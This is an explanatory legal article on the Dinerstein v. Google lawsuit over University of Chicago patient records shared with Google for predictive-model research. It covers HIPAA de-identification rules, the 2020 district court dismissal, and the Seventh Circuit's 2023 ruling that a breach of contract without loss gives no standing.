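# Dinerstein v. Google: the lawsuit over University of Chicago patient records used to train AI

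## The research partnership and the privacy rules it worked under, 2016 to 2018

*Dinerstein v. Google* was a lawsuit over patient records that the University of Chicago and its Medical Center (together, "the University") gave to Google for training predictive models. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, brought it in 2019 for himself and everyone else whose records had gone to Google. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2020), dismissed the case, mostly because the complaint did not state valid legal claims. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in July 2023, but on the ground that Dinerstein had not described an injury that would allow a federal court to hear the case.

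### The agreement and the transfer

The project used electronic health records, a hospital's digital files of its patients' diagnoses, drugs, test results, vital signs and clinicians' notes. Machine learning software finds statistical patterns in examples, and it needs many of them. In December 2016 the University and Google signed a data use agreement, a contract setting out what Google could do with the records. The agreement covered every patient aged eighteen or older who had used the University's inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between January 1, 2010 and June 30, 2016.

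The public announcement followed five months later, on May 17, 2017. UChicago Medicine, the university's hospital system, described an effort to build models that could help prevent unplanned readmissions, avoid costly complications and save lives. In *Partnering on machine learning in healthcare*, Google also named Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) as partners. Google said that healthcare-associated infections killed 99,000 people a year in the US and that unplanned readmissions cost as much as $17 billion.

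Chief Judge Sykes summarized the key terms of the agreement in the Seventh Circuit's opinion, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). Before transferring the records, the University would remove direct identifiers, except the dates of medical services and events. Google could use the records to identify key medical information, develop predictive models and assess how well the models worked. It could not disclose information from the records or use them "to identify any individual". The University could have the records returned or destroyed. According to the complaint, Google also received patients' ages.

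Under the agreement, the University received a "nonexclusive, perpetual license" to use Trained Models and Predictions for "internal non-commercial research purposes". The contract defined a trained model as the parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) produced by training on the records, and predictions as the model's outputs. It used a separate term, Model Software, for the program that does the training and computes the predictions. Dinerstein's complaint described the licence as one to use Google's software. Google disputed that, and the district court said it could not tell exactly what the University had received. Whether the licence made the transfer of records a sale became one of the main questions in 2020.

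### The 2018 study

The results appeared as a preprint in January 2018 and later that year in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) used records from Chicago and UCSF. Most of the authors worked at Google. One of them was Michael Howell, whom the hospital had quoted as its chief quality officer in its announcement the year before.

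Hospital prediction models at the time used few variables. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a review that found a median of 27, and somebody had to choose, extract and clean those variables again for each new prediction task. The researchers wanted to skip that work and give the model the entire patient record.

The team first put each hospital's data into a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which specifies each entry's type, such as a medication order, but keeps the hospital's own codes. They then put each patient's entries in time order and split them into tokens, or single pieces of data such as the name of a drug. They rescaled numbers and split clinicians' notes into one token per word. The model's input was the patient's entire record up to the moment of prediction. The team did not translate one hospital's codes into the other's, and they trained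 separate models for each hospital, using three types of neural network and combining their outputs.

The study covered 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 adults. The larger figure is described in the abstract as a number of patients, but the results section makes clear that it counts stays. Split into tokens, the records contained 46,864,534,945 data points, or about 217,000 per stay by the time of discharge. The patient count covers both hospitals and only people admitted for at least 24 hours, so it is not the number of patients whose records Chicago sent, which included people seen only at a clinic. The paper dates the Chicago data from 2009 to 2016, while the date range in the agreement starts in 2010.

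The team predicted four things: death in hospital, an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, a stay of seven days or more, and the full list of diagnosis codes at discharge. They scored the models on patients held back from training, mainly with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). To see what it means, pick at random one patient who died in hospital and one who did not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher risk score, with ties counted as half:

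AUROC = P(score of a patient with the event > score of a patient without it) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The paper's tables label the two hospitals A and B.

| Outcome and time of prediction | Hospital A: new model | Hospital A: older method | Hospital B: new model | Hospital B: older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
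| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stay of 7 days or more, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All discharge diagnoses, at discharge | 0.90 | none | 0.90 | none |

The researchers built their own versions of published scores to represent the older methods. For predicting deaths, they added variables to make the older score more accurate, which makes the gap in accuracy more convincing.

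An AUROC of 0.95 describes how well a model ranks patients by risk; it doesn't mean the model is right 95% of the time. Only 2.3% of the stays ended in death, so even a good ranking produces many false alarms. Rajkomar and colleagues therefore also calculated how many flagged patients a clinical team would have to check for each one who went on to die, if the alarm was set to catch 80% of deaths. At Hospital A the number was 7.4 with the new model and 14.3 with the older score, and at Hospital B it was 8.0 and 15.4. With the new model, a team would have about half as many patients to check for each death, which is probably a more useful result for a ward than the AUROC.

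The models were less accurate at predicting diagnoses than their AUROC of 0.90 suggests. They reached about 0.4 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted codes that were right with the share of right codes that the models found. There were some 14,000 codes to choose from. The study also used only past patients, whose outcomes the hospitals already knew. According to the paper, only forward-looking trials could show whether such predictions improve care.

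The details that matter for the lawsuit are in the paper's methods section. The Chicago data kept the dates of service and included free-text notes, which Rajkomar and colleagues described as de-identified. The UCSF data had neither. The models did about equally well at both hospitals, but Rajkomar and colleagues warned against concluding that the notes added nothing, because the two groups of patients differed. The paper did not measure how much the notes, the hardest part of a record to de-identify, helped the models, and it left that question to future research.

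The partnership's paper includes one example of how the models could use clinical notes. A woman with metastatic breast cancer had a record of 175,639 tokens. A day after admission, the new method put her risk of death at 19.9%, against 9.3% from the older score. She died ten days after admission. The models picked out, among other things, phrases in her notes about fluid and infection around the lungs. She was presumably a Chicago patient, since only Chicago supplied notes.

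### What HIPAA allows

HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, and the rules under it limit how hospitals and insurers disclose protected health information, which is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. A hospital can disclose records more freely if it removes more of the identifying details.

If a hospital removes enough identifying information from patient data, the data count as de-identified and the limits on using and sharing them no longer apply. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives two ways to do this. In the first, a qualified expert finds and documents that the risk of the recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The expert must consider the data together with other information reasonably available to the recipient, so the finding can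 depend on who receives the data. In the second, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most geographic detail and every part of a date except the year, and must not actually know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

A limited data set falls between fully identified and de-identified patient records. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns and zip codes. The data is still protected health information, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or its own health care operations. The recipient must also sign a data use agreement promising, among other things, not to identify or contact the patients. The ban on identification in Google's contract was therefore a standard term that the regulation requires.

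An invented record shows the difference:

| Item in the record | Full record | Limited data set | De-identified by checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | removed | removed |
| Date of birth | May 2, 1966 | May 2, 1966 | 1966 |
| Age | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Address | 12 Elm Street, Chicago, IL 60637 | Chicago, IL 60637 | IL 606 |
| Medical record number | 0044172 | removed | removed |
| Admission | March 9, 2014 | March 9, 2014 | 2014 |
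| Diagnosis | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Note | "Ms. Ruiz fell ill on March 7. Brother Luis drove her in." | "[Name] fell ill on March 7. Brother [name] drove her in." | "[Name] fell ill in 2014. Brother [name] drove her in." |

The expert route has no column because it has no fixed list of details to remove. An expert could approve a version with the admission date left in, or insist on removing more than the checklist requires. Mistakes are most likely in the last row, because a computer can delete a column of names in one step, but names and dates inside sentences have to be found one at a time.

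The Chicago records did not meet HIPAA's checklist for de-identified data, because they kept their dates of service. The data use agreement calls them a "Limited Data Set", while the study calls them "de-identified" except for the dates. The study's term would be correct under HIPAA only if an expert had approved the data, and Dinerstein would allege that no expert had, or that the expert got it wrong. The Seventh Circuit later called the records "anonymized", a term HIPAA does not define. HIPAA would not have restricted what Google did with de-identified data, but a limited data set required a contract and was subject to the rule against selling records.

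Hospitals can also share records for research without asking patients if an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, waives the need for permission. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, the federal office responsible for HIPAA, says in its guidance *Research* that the board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the protected information. According to Rajkomar and colleagues, review boards at each institution approved the study with a waiver of consent or an exemption.

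A hospital needs the patient's written permission to sell protected health information. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a sale broadly, as a disclosure for which the hospital "directly or indirectly receives remuneration" from the recipient. Disclosures for research are exempt from this rule if the hospital accepts only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data.

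A patient who thinks a hospital has broken these rules cannot sue under HIPAA. The Secretary of Health and Human Services and state attorneys general enforce the law. Dinerstein therefore had to rely on Illinois law, and mainly on promises in the paperwork he received at the hospital.

### Standing and the motion to dismiss

Dinerstein also needed standing, the right to bring a case at all, which everyone who sues in federal court must have. It requires a real and personal injury, already suffered or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Google and the University challenged his standing and the validity of his claims in motions to dismiss. On such a motion, the judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true and decides whether they would be enough for a case. This happens before either side has to hand over evidence, so neither court examined the transferred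 records or tested how well the University had removed identifying details from the notes.

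## The 2019 complaint and the 2020 dismissal

Matt Dinerstein stayed at the University's hospital from June 4 to June 7, 2015, and again from June 25 to June 27. His lawyers at Edelson PC, a Chicago firm, filed the *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2019) on June 26, 2019. He sued on behalf of probably hundreds of thousands of people. He sought damages and a court order requiring Google to stop using the records and delete them.

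Google and the University moved to dismiss the case that August. According to a trade-press report that the blogger Dissent reposted in *Google, Medical Center Ask Court to Dismiss Privacy Lawsuit* (2019), they argued that they had used a secure process that complied with HIPAA and that Dinerstein had shown no harm. Dinerstein responded in October with an *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2019), the version the court ruled on.

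The biggest change concerned payment. In June Dinerstein wrote that Google had "obtained" the records, but in October he wrote that the University had "sold" them in exchange for a perpetual licence to Google's software. He also first wrote that the University had handed over the records for Google's "own commercial gain", then that it had sold them "as part of a research study". This second change later helped the defendants, because HIPAA has exceptions for research.

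### The promises, the claims and the answers

Dinerstein based his contract claims on two documents he had received at the hospital. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer quoted both in her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020). In the admission form, called the Authorization, the University promised "all efforts" to protect his privacy. It also promised to use his medical information only in line with federal law, state law and its own Notice of Privacy Practices. In the Notice, it promised to get his written permission before selling that information.

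In the Authorization, Dinerstein also agreed that the University could use and share his medical information "in any form" for research if its review board had approved the research and the risk was minimal. He accepted that the research might have commercial value and that he would not be compensated. The Notice allowed researchers to share patient information without patients' permission if the group overseeing research agreed. Dinerstein pointed out that neither document stated that pat ​ients' records might go to Google.

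He brought seven claims:

- Against the University: consumer fraud under an Illinois statute, breach of an express (written) contract, breach of an implied contract, and unjust enrichment, meaning that it had unfairly kept money patients paid.
- Against Google: interference with the patients' contracts, and unjust enrichment from the records.
- Against both: intrusion upon seclusion, the legal wrong of prying into someone's private affairs.

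In a press statement quoted in WTTW News' *Google, University of Chicago Sued Over Patient Data* (2019), the University called the claims "without merit" and said its medical center had complied with privacy law. The Chicago Tribune's *University of Chicago Medical Center's data sharing with Google* (2019) reported that the hospital had said on its website that it removed names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers before sharing the records. Google said that its research could help save lives and that it took HIPAA seriously, including in its use of the "limited data set" from Chicago. A limited data set is still protected health information, so Google's use of the term would be hard to reconcile with an argument that HIPAA did not cover the records at all.

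Both defendants argued that Dinerstein had no injury that gave him standing. The University said a breach of contract that caused no loss was a purely legal injury. It also said that its promise to follow the law created no contract, since it had to follow the law anyway, and that Dinerstein had signed away any claim to compensation. Google argued that his allegations were just as consistent with obeying HIPAA as with violating it.

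### How Google could have matched records to people

Dinerstein argued that Google could identify patients by matching the dates in their records with its location data. The records showed when each patient entered and left the hospital and when staff treated them. Google collected location data through Android phones, apps such as Maps and Waze, and its map of Wi-Fi networks. Dinerstein had a Google account in 2015 and carried a phone with Google apps during his stays. Google could therefore look for a phone that had arrived and left at the times in a record, check the owner's age and sex against the record, and get the name from the account. It could also compare the record with searches about a particular procedure. The clinicians' notes might also help identify patients, and Dinerstein alleged that nobody had independently checked how well the University redacted them.

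His own two stays show how much dates can reveal. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hospital admits 80 adults a day and one in ten stays exactly three nights. Someone who knows only that Dinerstein was there from June 4 to June 7 has this many records to choose from:

80 × 1/10 = 8

Now add the second stay. Suppose 15% of patients return within 30 days, spread evenly over those days, and one in five of them stays exactly two nights. The chance that any other patient on the list also came back on June 25 for two nights is:

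0.15 ÷ 30 × 1/5 = 0.001

Seven other patients are on the list, so the expected number who fit both stays by coincidence is 7 × 0.001 = 0.007. Matching on both stays therefore almost certainly reduces the eight candidates to one. This comparison would not work if the University had cut every date down to the year, as HIPAA's checklist for de-identified data requires.

Real location data would be messier, because phones run out of battery and a relative who slept at the bedside during both stays would leave the same trail as the patient. But the basic idea is plausible. According to Dinerstein, the University's informatics officer, Samuel Volchenboum, gave a similar warning at a Google conference in 2017, saying that removing everything HIPAA requires "might not be enough" to keep a patient anonymous.

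### The two studies in the complaint

Dinerstein cited two studies to show that re-identification was already a serious risk. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Latanya Sweeney used a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011, without names, that the state sold for $50. She searched newspapers for people whose hospitalization had made the news, mostly after car crashes or assaults, and found 81 who could have been in the file. The stories often gave a name, age, home town and reason for the hospital visit, and public records supplied a birth date and zip code. She then looked for a single record in the file that matched each person's details.

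She found a matching record for 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. A reporter reached eight of them, and all eight confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records included details such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, even though most of these people had gone to hospital after a crash.

In the complaint, Dinerstein wrongly wrote that the researchers had re-identified 43% of the discharge records. The 43% refers to people whose hospital visits had been in the newspaper, and the 35 matched records were about one in 18,500 of those in the file. Washington's data also included five-digit zip codes and ages in months, which is more detail than HIPAA's checklist allows, because state data collections are exempt from HIPAA. But Sweeney had only the month of discharge, while Google had exact dates. Her study is decent evidence that knowing roughly when and why someone was in hospital can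 be enough to find their record.

The other study is further from the facts of the case. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, took data from a national health survey whose participants had worn activity monitors for a week. They trained software on each person's movements from Monday to Wednesday, together with six demographic facts: age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. Then they gave it the movements from Thursday and Friday with the same six facts, and had it predict the person's record number. It was right for about 95% of adults. The results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey show where that accuracy came from:

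| Information used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Six demographic facts and activity | 95% |
| Six demographic facts alone | 81% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32% |
| Activity alone | 6% |

The study used no hospital records, and its matching relied mostly on ordinary demographic facts. In the main test, everyone in the second data set was also in the first, which made matching easier, and Na and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the overlap shrank. They argued that matching a record number is mathematically the same as matching a name. That's true for the software, but someone trying to identify real people would first need the same information about them under their names.

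Neither study tested phone locations against hospital dates, so neither supports Dinerstein's June 2019 statement that Google's ability to re-identify the records was "a certainty". Pallmeyer noted in her ruling that he never alleged Google had identified him or anyone else.

### What counted as an injury

Pallmeyer dismissed the case on September 4, 2020, although she agreed with Dinerstein on several important points. She first considered standing, and called it "a close call" whether a broken contract is enough without financial loss. The Seventh Circuit had held in 2014, in a dispute between J.P. Morgan Chase and two of its customers, that breaking a contract injures the other party even if that party loses no money. The Supreme Court had since ruled, in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), that members of a pension plan could not sue over its management because they had lost nothing. Pallmeyer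 decided that *Thole* did not control this case because it concerned a federal pensions statute.

Pallmeyer also accepted the invasion of privacy as an injury. Earlier in 2020, the Seventh Circuit had let a worker sue over vending machines that used her fingerprints, and had compared the harm to trespass, which is a wrong even when the trespasser damages nothing. Pallmeyer said she would have agreed with Google if the only injury were the risk of it identifying patients. But Dinerstein also alleged that Google had acquired his private records without his permission and still had them. The Seventh Circuit later disagreed with her about standing.

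Dinerstein's third theory was that Google and the University had taken something valuable that belonged to him. Pallmeyer rejected it because Dinerstein cited no authority that HIPAA or Illinois law gives patients a property right in their health data. Even if he had such a right, he had not shown that his records were worth less to him after the transfer. Google's gain did not establish standing, which depends on what the plaintiff lost.

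The consumer fraud claim failed at this stage. The Illinois statute requires an actual economic loss, and Dinerstein claimed one on the grounds that he might have paid less or gone to another hospital if he had known what the University would do. The Seventh Circuit had been sceptical of that argument in cases about data breaches at the retailer Neiman Marcus and the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's.

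### Which promises the University might have broken

Pallmeyer then found the contract's promise of "all efforts" too vague to enforce, because the documents did not specify what efforts the University had to make. A broad reading could also have conflicted with the Authorization's specific permission to share records for research.

The promise to follow federal law helped Dinerstein more. Following earlier Seventh Circuit cases about mortgages and student loans, Pallmeyer held that a patient can sue over a contractual promise to obey a federal law even if the law itself gives him no right to sue. She rejected the University's argument, which courts in other states had accepted, that Dinerstein was using a contract to get around the ban on private HIPAA lawsuits.

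Dinerstein still had to describe a violation, which the research exceptions made difficult. He had not alleged that the notes or any other part of the records contained an identifier banned from a limited data set. His complaint said the transfer was for research, and the data use agreement he had attached appeared to meet the requirements. The published study reported approval by review boards. Dinerstein replied that the University should have to prove, after both sides had exchanged evidence, that it had met the conditions. Pallmeyer found no case law on this point and put the burden on him.

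However, these exceptions do not allow a hospital to accept just any payment for the data. Pallmeyer's reasoning on the alleged sale went as follows:

1. The records failed HIPAA's checklist, and Dinerstein alleged that no expert had properly approved them. If so, they were protected health information.
2. HIPAA's definition of a sale uses the word "remuneration". Other parts of the rules use the narrower term "financial remuneration", so remuneration on its own can include things other than money.
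3. Pallmeyer wrote that the University's licence to the trained models and their predictions "appears to qualify as direct or indirect remuneration".
4. The licence was not a cost-based fee, the only payment the research exceptions allow.

The University argued that a sale normally involves money, citing *Black's Law Dictionary*, and that its licence to use the models covered only internal, non-commercial research. Google described the deal as a mutual exchange of research information and noted that the University could demand its records back. Pallmeyer answered that HIPAA's definition of a sale controls. Under that definition, a hospital can sell records even if it still owns them, and she saw no reason why the limits on the licence would stop it from being payment.

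She reached the same conclusion about the Notice, which was arguably stricter than HIPAA because it required permission for every sale, with no exception for a fee that only covers costs. That difference also answered the University's argument that it had promised nothing beyond its existing legal duties. The promise to follow state law did not help Dinerstein. Illinois gives patients the right to refuse to participate in research programs, but Pallmeyer read that right as covering research that diagnoses or treats patients directly, not studies of their old records.

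Her finding on the sale meant only that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged a HIPAA violation, not that the University had committed one. At a trial, the University could have tried to show that a qualified expert had approved the records, or that the licence was not given in exchange for them.

### Why the contract claim failed

A breach of contract claim in Illinois also requires damages, and Dinerstein could not show any that the law recognized. He had alleged anxiety and distress, but Illinois allows compensation for those in contract cases only in special circumstances, which he had not described. The University also pointed out that he had agreed to get no compensation from research. Pallmeyer didn't dismiss the claim on that basis, because a party that seriously breaches a contract can lose the benefit of its terms, and the seriousness of a breach is usually a question for trial.

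That left two ways of calculating a financial loss. The first was overpayment. Dinerstein argued that part of what he paid the hospital was for privacy that he did not receive. He would have needed facts showing that the same treatment was worth less without the promised privacy, for example $19,800 instead of a hypothetical price of $20,000. He alleged only that an unknown part of the price had paid for privacy, and Pallmeyer agreed with other courts that this was not enough. An Illinois appeals court had also rejected overpayment as a measure of contract damages in 2018, though its decision was not binding.

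The other was a royalty, the fee Google or the University would supposedly have paid him if they had negotiated for his records. Courts award royalties mainly for the use of a patent or other intellectual property without permission. Dinerstein had not shown that he owned his health information in that sense, and he cited no Illinois case that awarded a royalty for breach of contract. Pallmeyer added that the University had received only a licence for non-commercial research, whereas the defendant in his main precedent had used stolen information for its own business.

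Pallmeyer held that a breach of contract was enough to give Dinerstein standing, citing an old rule that courts can award a small, symbolic sum when a breach causes no harm. Somewhat oddly, she did not discuss that rule when she dismissed the claim for lack of economic damages.

The implied contract claim failed because a written contract already covered the same subject. The interference claim failed because Dinerstein asserted that Google meant to make the University break its promises but alleged no facts to show it. The University had in fact assured Google in the data use agreement that it had the right to disclose the records.

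Intrusion upon seclusion covers acts such as wiretapping or looking through someone's windows, and Pallmeyer thought the transfer of records was different. Dinerstein had effectively dropped this claim by then and asked her to recognize a claim for breach of medical confidentiality instead. Courts in states such as Vermont and Connecticut allow patients to sue for that, but Illinois courts had not, and Pallmeyer, as a federal judge, declined to create new state law. The unjust enrichment claims depended on the others and failed with them.

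Pallmeyer gave Dinerstein until October 15, 2020 to file another amended complaint. He appealed to the Seventh Circuit instead.

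## The 2023 appeal ruling and the dispute over broken promises

Three judges of the Seventh Circuit heard Dinerstein's appeal on September 17, 2021 and ruled unanimously on July 11, 2023, in an opinion by Chief Judge Sykes. They agreed with Pallmeyer that the case should end, but mostly for different reasons. She had found that Dinerstein could sue for breach of contract and loss of privacy, but rejected those claims on their merits. The appeals court held that he had no standing for any claim, so it had no power to decide whether the University had broken its promises.

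Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court made standing harder to establish. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly linked 8,185 people to a government list of suspected terrorists and other security threats. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to possible creditors had suffered a real injury. The other 6,332 had the same legal right to an accurate file, but the agency had not sent their files to anyone.

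Sykes tested each of Dinerstein's alleged injuries against that decision. She did not consider his implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, because he had left them out of his opening brief.

### The records the court called anonymized

Dinerstein argued that the University invaded his privacy by handing over the records, even if Google never identified him. Under *TransUnion*, an intangible harm like this counts only if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized. Sykes thought the nearest match was the legal wrong of publicizing someone's private life. Dinerstein had found no case allowing such a claim over anonymized information, and Sykes doubted that sharing it could injure anyone. The comparison was also difficult because publicity normally means telling the public at large, and the University had sent the records to one company.

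Dinerstein replied that the University had not anonymized the records well enough. He cited the 2017 talk by Samuel Volchenboum, the University's informatics officer, about clues such as age, home and family relations that can remain in a record. But he alleged nothing to connect the "typical" process in the talk with the one the University had used for Google. Apart from the dates, he named no detail that the University should have removed but had not, and alleged only that some identifying information "may have evaded redaction". He had not seen what the University sent, and he could not demand to see it at this stage of the case.

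Calling the records "anonymized" is harder to defend because, as Sykes acknowledged, they kept the actual dates of medical services and events. Because of those dates, the records failed HIPAA's checklist for de-identified data, and Pallmeyer had accepted that they could still be protected health information. The agreement also described them as a limited data set.

Sykes wrote that Dinerstein had not alleged "that the date stamps alone were impermissibly identifying". That may be right, but his theory was that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with its location data. She described that theory a few paragraphs later, as a risk for the future. She also cited a case in which the California Supreme Court wrote that a "complete lack of identification or identifiability" would seemingly defeat a claim over private facts. That precedent fits the facts poorly. If Google could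 match a record to a named phone owner, the record doesn't completely lack identifiability.

A different word would probably not have changed the outcome. Dinerstein still had not alleged that Google identified him, and after *TransUnion* a HIPAA violation would not have been an injury on its own. The word matters more to people who cite the opinion later, because the court did not decide that hospital records with full dates and free-text notes are de-identified under HIPAA. A hospital that assumed they are could overlook the required contract and the rule against selling records.

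### The risk that Google would identify patients later

Dinerstein also argued that Google might identify him in the future. This risk could not support a claim for damages, because after *TransUnion* a plaintiff can get money only for harm that has already happened. A court can issue an order to prevent future harm only if the harm is "certainly impending". Sykes found that it was not, because Google had promised in the data use agreement not to identify anyone, and Dinerstein did not allege that it had tried or intended to.

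She relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers and human rights groups feared that the US government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. For that to happen, the government would have had to target those people, get authorization, intercept their communications, and happen to catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court found this chain of events too speculative.

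In *Remijas* (2015) and *Lewert* (2016), the Seventh Circuit had let customers sue over the risk of fraud after hackers stole their card numbers from Neiman Marcus and P.F. Chang's. Sykes pointed out that those cases were different because hackers steal card numbers to use them, whereas nothing suggested that Google had obtained the records mainly to find out who the patients were.

That is a fair distinction, but the court relied heavily on a promise Google made to the University, not to the patients. If Google did match a patient's record to his identity, he would be unlikely to find out. Under the court's approach, he would need to allege some sign of an attempt before he could demand evidence of one.

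### Overpayment and the University's gain

Dinerstein's claims of financial loss failed again. He still argued that he had overpaid, though Sykes noted that his insurer had paid. She wrote that courts had accepted overpayment as an injury only in cases about defective products, and he had not alleged that anything was wrong with his treatment. It was also implausible that the University had charged a separate fee for confidentiality, since it had reserved the right to share records for research.

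Dinerstein's best precedent was *Carlsen v. GameStop* (2016), in which the Eighth Circuit found that a subscriber to a digital magazine had standing because he claimed that a subscription with weaker privacy was worth less than the one he had paid for. Sykes would not extend that reasoning to hospitals. She added that Dinerstein had agreed to let his information be used for research and to receive no compensation. Pallmeyer had declined to rely on the compensation clause.

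Dinerstein also wanted a share of what the University had gained, a licence to use the trained models. Under Illinois law, medical records belong to the provider, even though patients have a right to inspect and copy them. The court had rejected a similar argument in *Silha v. ACT* (2015). Students had agreed that college testing agencies could share their information, but the agencies had not disclosed that they were selling it. The students had no standing because the sales had not cost them anything, and Sykes held that the same was true of Dinerstein.

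### A broken contract without a loss

Dinerstein's last argument was that the broken promise was itself an injury. The court's answer has the widest reach of anything in the opinion, because it applies to contracts of every kind. Sykes reasoned as follows:

1. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website for publishing false information about him. The Supreme Court held that a company does not automatically cause a concrete injury by violating someone's rights under a statute.
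2. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". Both cases concerned statutes, but Sykes read the principle as covering all lawsuits.
3. Contracts create legal rights. Someone who breaks a contract therefore causes an injury in law, and the other party must show some further harm.
4. In *Thole*, the pension case that Pallmeyer had set aside, the Supreme Court described the plan as "more in the nature of a contract" and still found that its members had no standing. Sykes inferred that a breach of contract without harm is not enough either.

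Pallmeyer had relied instead on the Seventh Circuit's own 2014 decision in favour of J.P. Morgan Chase. Sykes answered that the bank had faced a real cost, since it would have had to pay for an arbitration it had never agreed to. Any broader statement in the 2014 opinion was no longer binding.

She accepted that courts had traditionally heard contract cases in which the plaintiff had lost nothing, and had awarded nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar. But she considered historical precedent "necessary, but not sufficient". It can help show that a real harm is of a kind courts recognize, but it cannot turn a purely legal injury into a factual one.

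For the third step, Sykes accurately quoted the reasoning of a law professor but did not mention his conclusion. *Standing and Contracts* (Hessick, 2021) explained that the logic of *Spokeo* extends to contracts, so a plaintiff would need some factual harm beyond the breach. Hessick took this as a strong reason to think that the Supreme Court had decided *Spokeo* wrongly and should overturn it. In one of his examples, a builder installs a different make of pipe from the one in the contract. The pipe is just as good and is hidden inside the wall, so the owner has no factual loss to show a federal court, even though the builder broke the promise. Hessick expected many promises about privacy to become unenforceable in federal court for the same reason.

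### Objections and replies

In *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* (Colorado Lawyer, 2024), Denver lawyer John Crisham criticized the ruling. He thought it incompatible with the long tradition of nominal damages, and said the court had not adequately addressed *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021). In that case, the Supreme Court let a former college student sue officials over his right to free speech when the only remedy left was nominal damages. The majority relied on the old common-law view that every legal injury causes damage. Sykes instead quoted Chief Justice Roberts, the sole dissenter, on the danger of turning federal courts into moot courts.

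*Uzuegbunam* concerned a different part of standing. Everyone agreed that the student had an injury, and the justices had to decide only whether nominal damages could remedy it. Crisham anticipated this objection and reasonably answered that the difference still does not reconcile the Seventh Circuit's rule with the history. Under that rule, a federal court can treat one dollar as an adequate remedy, but it can't hear one of the traditional cases for awarding it, a contract that someone broke without causing a loss.

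In March 2024, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia raised a more specific problem in *Attias et al v. CareFirst, Inc. et al*. The pension members in *Thole* had received every payment due to them, so the plan had not yet broken any promise to pay. Their complaint was about how others had managed the plan's money. By Cooper's count, six of the nine justices in *Thole* leaned against the rule that Sykes drew from the case. The four dissenters wrote that a breach of contract always creates a right to sue, even without financial harm. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wrote separately that the rights in question did not belong to the members under any contract, which implies that a breach of the members' own contract rights would have been different.

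Sykes had read the dissent the opposite way, as a sign that the majority had heard the argument and was not persuaded. But the majority could reject it simply because the plan had paid everyone in full, so *Thole* is weak support for her rule.

Cooper also read *TransUnion* more narrowly, as requiring a resemblance to some older harm only when a plaintiff sues over a new right created by Congress. In his view, a plaintiff suing over a contract doesn't have to show a resemblance, because American courts have heard contract suits since the country's founding. He thought it "somewhat ironic" that the Seventh Circuit had relied on Hessick.

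Bryant (2026) too defended the ruling, in *"Concrete Harm" or Wet Cement?*, a student comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, using the example of two borrowers who have repaid their loans. Tom has a right under a statute to get his original promissory note back, and Jerry has the same right under a contract. Each receives only a copy. If a breach of contract is enough to sue in federal court, Jerry can sue and Tom cannot, even though the same thing happened to both. Bryant argued that the historical test should compare injuries rather than types of lawsuit, and that both men have a purely legal injury.

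Cooper's reading offers an answer to this example, because contract rights have the long history that *TransUnion* requires and a newly created statutory right may not. But even Hessick recognized that a special rule for contracts creates a practical problem. Legislatures could avoid the injury requirement by declaring a statutory right to be an implied term of a contract, and private parties could avoid it by copying a statute into their agreements. Sykes's rule therefore has the advantage of consistency, but the Supreme Court told judges to look to history, and the history of contract cases favours Dinerstein.

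### How other courts have ruled

Sykes acknowledged "some tension" with other appeals courts but saw no direct conflict, partly because many of their decisions came before *TransUnion*. Cooper thought the appeals courts had "splintered".

| Federal appeals court | Case | Is a breach of contract enough for an injury? |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | *Katz v. Pershing* (2012) | Yes, before *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* |
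| D.C. Circuit | *Alston v. Flagstar Bank* (2015) | Yes, before *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* |
| Ninth Circuit | *Perry v. Newsom* (2021) | Possibly not |
| Sixth Circuit | *Glennborough Homeowners Association v. U.S. Postal Service* (2021) | Left open |
| Third Circuit | *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022) | Left open |
| Fifth Circuit | *Denning v. Bond Pharmacy* (2022) | Yes |
| Seventh Circuit | *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) | No |

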